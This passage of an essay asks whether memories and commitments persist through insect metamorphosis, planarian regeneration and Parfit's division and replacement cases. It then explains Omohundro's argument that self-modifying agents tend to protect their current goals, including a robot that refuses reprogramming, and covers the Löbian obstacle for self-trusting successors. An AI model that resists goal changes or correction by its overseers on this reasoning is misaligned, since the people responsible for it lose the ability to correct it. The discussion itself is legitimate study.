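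Of 41 caterpillars trained to associate a smell with a shock, 78% chose ordinary air over the smell. The researchers tested 27 of them again as moths, four to five weeks after the training, and 77% made the same choice. Insects that had experienced only the smell or only the shock showed no preference at either stage. To rule out a reaction to traces of the smell on the pupal cases, the researchers washed the cases of some trained insects, and those moths still avoided the smell. Putting the smell on the cases of untrained insects produced no aversion.

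Caterpillars trained earlier, in the third of five larval stages, still avoided the smell in the fifth stage but not as moths. Blackiston and colleagues suggest that the early memory may depend on neurons that lose their connections during metamorphosis, whereas the later one uses neurons that keep theirs. But they tested only 15 of these moths, and a group that small would have had only about an even chance of showing a statistically significant aversion even if they had remembered as well as the moths trained later.

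More recent work makes it risky to generalise to other insects. Poppinga, Mika and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence for aversive associative olfactory memory through metamorphosis in Drosophila*, gave fruit fly larvae five rounds of training to avoid a smell. The larvae still avoided it five hours later, but the adult flies didn't. The memory did not last even when genetic changes prevented most of the pruning in a set of neurons essential for learning. The results contradict an earlier report about fruit flies, though the researchers accept that other insects may keep such memories.

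Planarian flatworms can regrow an entire head, including the brain. In *An Automated Training Paradigm Reveals Long-term Memory in Planaria*, Shomrat and Levin (2013) got worms used to a dish with a rough floor. Planarians tend to explore an unfamiliar place before they eat, so worms that recognised the dish should have been quicker to eat a piece of liver there. A computer tracked the worms, which reduced the risk of observer bias. The worms remembered the dish for at least 14 days, long enough to grow a new brain. Shomrat and Levin then cut off trained worms' heads and let them regrow. After a brief reminder, these worms were quicker to feed in the dish than worms that hadn't known it before.

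The researchers suggest that traces of the memory remained outside the brain and shaped the new brain as it grew. According to Tufts Now's *Flatworms Lose Their Heads but Not Their Memories* (2013), they hadn't identified how this would happen.

Some older evidence for learning in planarians now looks weaker. Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026), in *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, tried to reproduce experiments from the 1960s in which worms seemed to learn that a light signalled a shock. They gave 12 worms 125 pairings of light and shock, and the worms became no more likely to contract when the light came on. Human scoring was also unreliable, as two observers agreed in only 22% of the trials where at least one of them saw a contraction. Kelso and colleagues didn't test Shomrat and Levin's method, which used a different task, so their failure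 doesn't refute the 2013 result, but it does remove some of the support that earlier successes seemed to give it.

If the moths and the worms do remember, the moths have kept an aversion to a smell and the worms have kept their familiarity with a dish. Familiarity isn't a goal, and nobody offered the moths a reward for approaching the smell, so we don't know what they would give up to avoid it. To find a retained commitment, an experimenter would have to show that an animal pursued a goal despite losses or obstacles before the change, and did so again afterwards.

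Memory and goals can also change independently. A caterpillar mostly eats, while a moth has to find a mate, so the moth may remember what the caterpillar learned and use it for a different goal. Conversely, Peter could lose all memory of the past six years and still run upstairs when he heard Nell. Doctors hope to treat some brain diseases by replacing damaged tissue, and Levin told Scientific American, "We really don't know what that could do to a patient's personality or memories."

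### Whose commitment is it after copying?

A planarian can reproduce by splitting in two, and *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories* discusses evidence that the tail of a trained worm can keep what the worm learned. Both pieces can grow into complete worms, and it is hard to say which is the original. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a human version of this problem. His body is fatally injured, and surgeons transplant one half of his brain into the body of each of his two identical brothers. Two people wake up with his character and apparent memories of his life.

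They can't both be Parfit, because they are two different people, and there is no good reason to pick one over the other. But if only one transplant had worked, he would have survived. It is hard to believe that a second success could be as bad for him as dying. Parfit concludes that psychological continuity, not identity, is what matters in survival. This continuity consists of overlapping chains of memories, intentions, character traits and other mental connections, and after the division both people have it with Parfit.

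If Peter divided in this way, two men would get up for Nell. It would be strange to say that his commitment had ended because two people now had it. If his goal is that she be safe, both men have the same goal and can take turns. But if he wants to be the one who keeps her safe, each man can prevent the other from getting what he wants.

Debts are harder to divide. If Peter owed his sister £1,000, she shouldn't receive £2,000 just because there are now two of him, but it is unclear which of the men should pay her. We could find out whether both men love Nell without a legal rule, but the law would need one to decide who pays the debt, as it would if a company copied a robot that had been carrying out a contract.

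Gradual replacement leaves only one candidate for being the original person, but it makes it hard to say when that person no longer exists. In another of Parfit's examples, surgeons could replace any proportion of his cells with cells that make him more like Greta Garbo. Replacing very few would leave him almost unchanged, and replacing them all would produce someone just like her. It is hard to believe that replacing one more cell could determine whether he survives.

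On many accounts, commitment comes in degrees, so it can fade without any sharp boundary. Suppose Peter has a hundred operations, and each makes him more willing to go back to sleep, but by too little for anyone to notice. After the last one, he might ignore every alarm. His doctors should compare him with how he was before the first operation, not only with how he was last week.

### Why an agent may protect its goal

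An agent that can alter itself has to decide which alterations to make. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that it will usually try to keep its present goals, because it judges the results of a change by those goals:

```
best change = the change m that maximises E[ U_now(what happens) | m ]
```

Here E is the expected value, and U_now measures how well the outcome meets the goal the agent has before the change. Suppose a robot's goal is to deliver parcels, and it expects to deliver 1,000 next year. It would accept an upgrade that raised that number to 1,200, but it would refuse a new program that made it care about tidying the depot instead and deliver only 50 parcels, even if its future self would be happy with a tidy depot.

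In 2016, Tom Everitt and colleagues compared agents that evaluate changes to themselves in different ways. An agent that judged the future by whatever goal it would have after the change could give itself a goal so easy that it was bound to succeed. If an agent left self-modification out of its predictions, it might change its goal by accident. Their result favoured agents that foresee the effects of changing themselves and judge those effects by their present goals.

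People sometimes use precommitment to protect a goal when they foresee that their future self won't share it. Parfit describes a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He asks her to promise never to revoke it, even if he changes his mind.

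The argument applies only to goals that concern what happens after the change. Someone with an idle urge to flick away a crumb has no reason to make the urge last. Other goals can also outweigh the one at risk. Peter might let his attachment go if he thought it was ruining his life and could arrange for Nell to be safe without him. An assistant whose goals depend on its user's mandate may accept a change of goal when the user asks for it.

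### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

To keep its goal through a change, an agent also has to predict what its altered self will do. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found a difficulty with this for agents that act only when they can prove that the action will serve their goal.

Suppose a robot like this proves things in a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules that includes basic arithmetic. It wants to build a successor with the same goal, the same rule for acting and the same system T. The successor will meet situations that the robot can't foresee, so the robot can't check each of its actions in advance. It tries a general argument instead:

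1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action achieves the goal.
2. If T proves that an action achieves the goal, then it does.
3. So every action the successor takes will achieve the goal.

The second step looks harmless, because the robot relies on T whenever it acts. But the robot has to prove this step within T, and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 gets in the way:

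```
If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.
```

φ can be any statement that T can express, such as "driving into the river achieves the goal". T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if it can already prove φ. So if T could prove the second step for every possible action, it would also prove that every action achieves the goal, including driving into the river.

The robot can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system if T can prove that the weaker system is reliable. But that successor can approve only one that uses a still weaker system. If the robot starts with ten systems, each able to prove the reliability of only the one below it, the successor that uses the last system can't approve another. A similar problem arises if the robot merely wants to leave itself running, because it can't prove in general that its own future proofs will be reliable.

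If T is in fact reliable, an identical successor will still do what the robot wants. But the robot can't establish this by its own standard of proof, so it may refuse to build a machine as trustworthy as itself.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but thought these only partly solved the underlying problem. They left open how a self-modifying agent should decide when it has only probabilities. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues made progress with *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. They proved that it learns to trust its later estimates. Roughly, its current probability for a statement, given that its later probability will be above 90%, is at least about 90%. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the method doesn't treat its later estimates as certain to be right.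 But logical induction forms beliefs and doesn't choose actions or successors. Its guarantees also hold only in the long run, and may take impractically long to apply.

Most agents don't demand proof. Peter expects to get up for Nell tomorrow because he has done it for six years. Relying on probabilities avoids the strict form of the obstacle, but small risks add up over many changes. If each new version of an agent has an independent 99% chance of keeping the goal, the chance that the first hundred all keep it is about 37%. If each has a 99.99% chance, it is about 99%. An agent could improve its chances by keeping a record of its original goal and checking each new version against it. This would work only if a version that had lost the goal still wanted to correct the mistake, or if somebody else could correct it.
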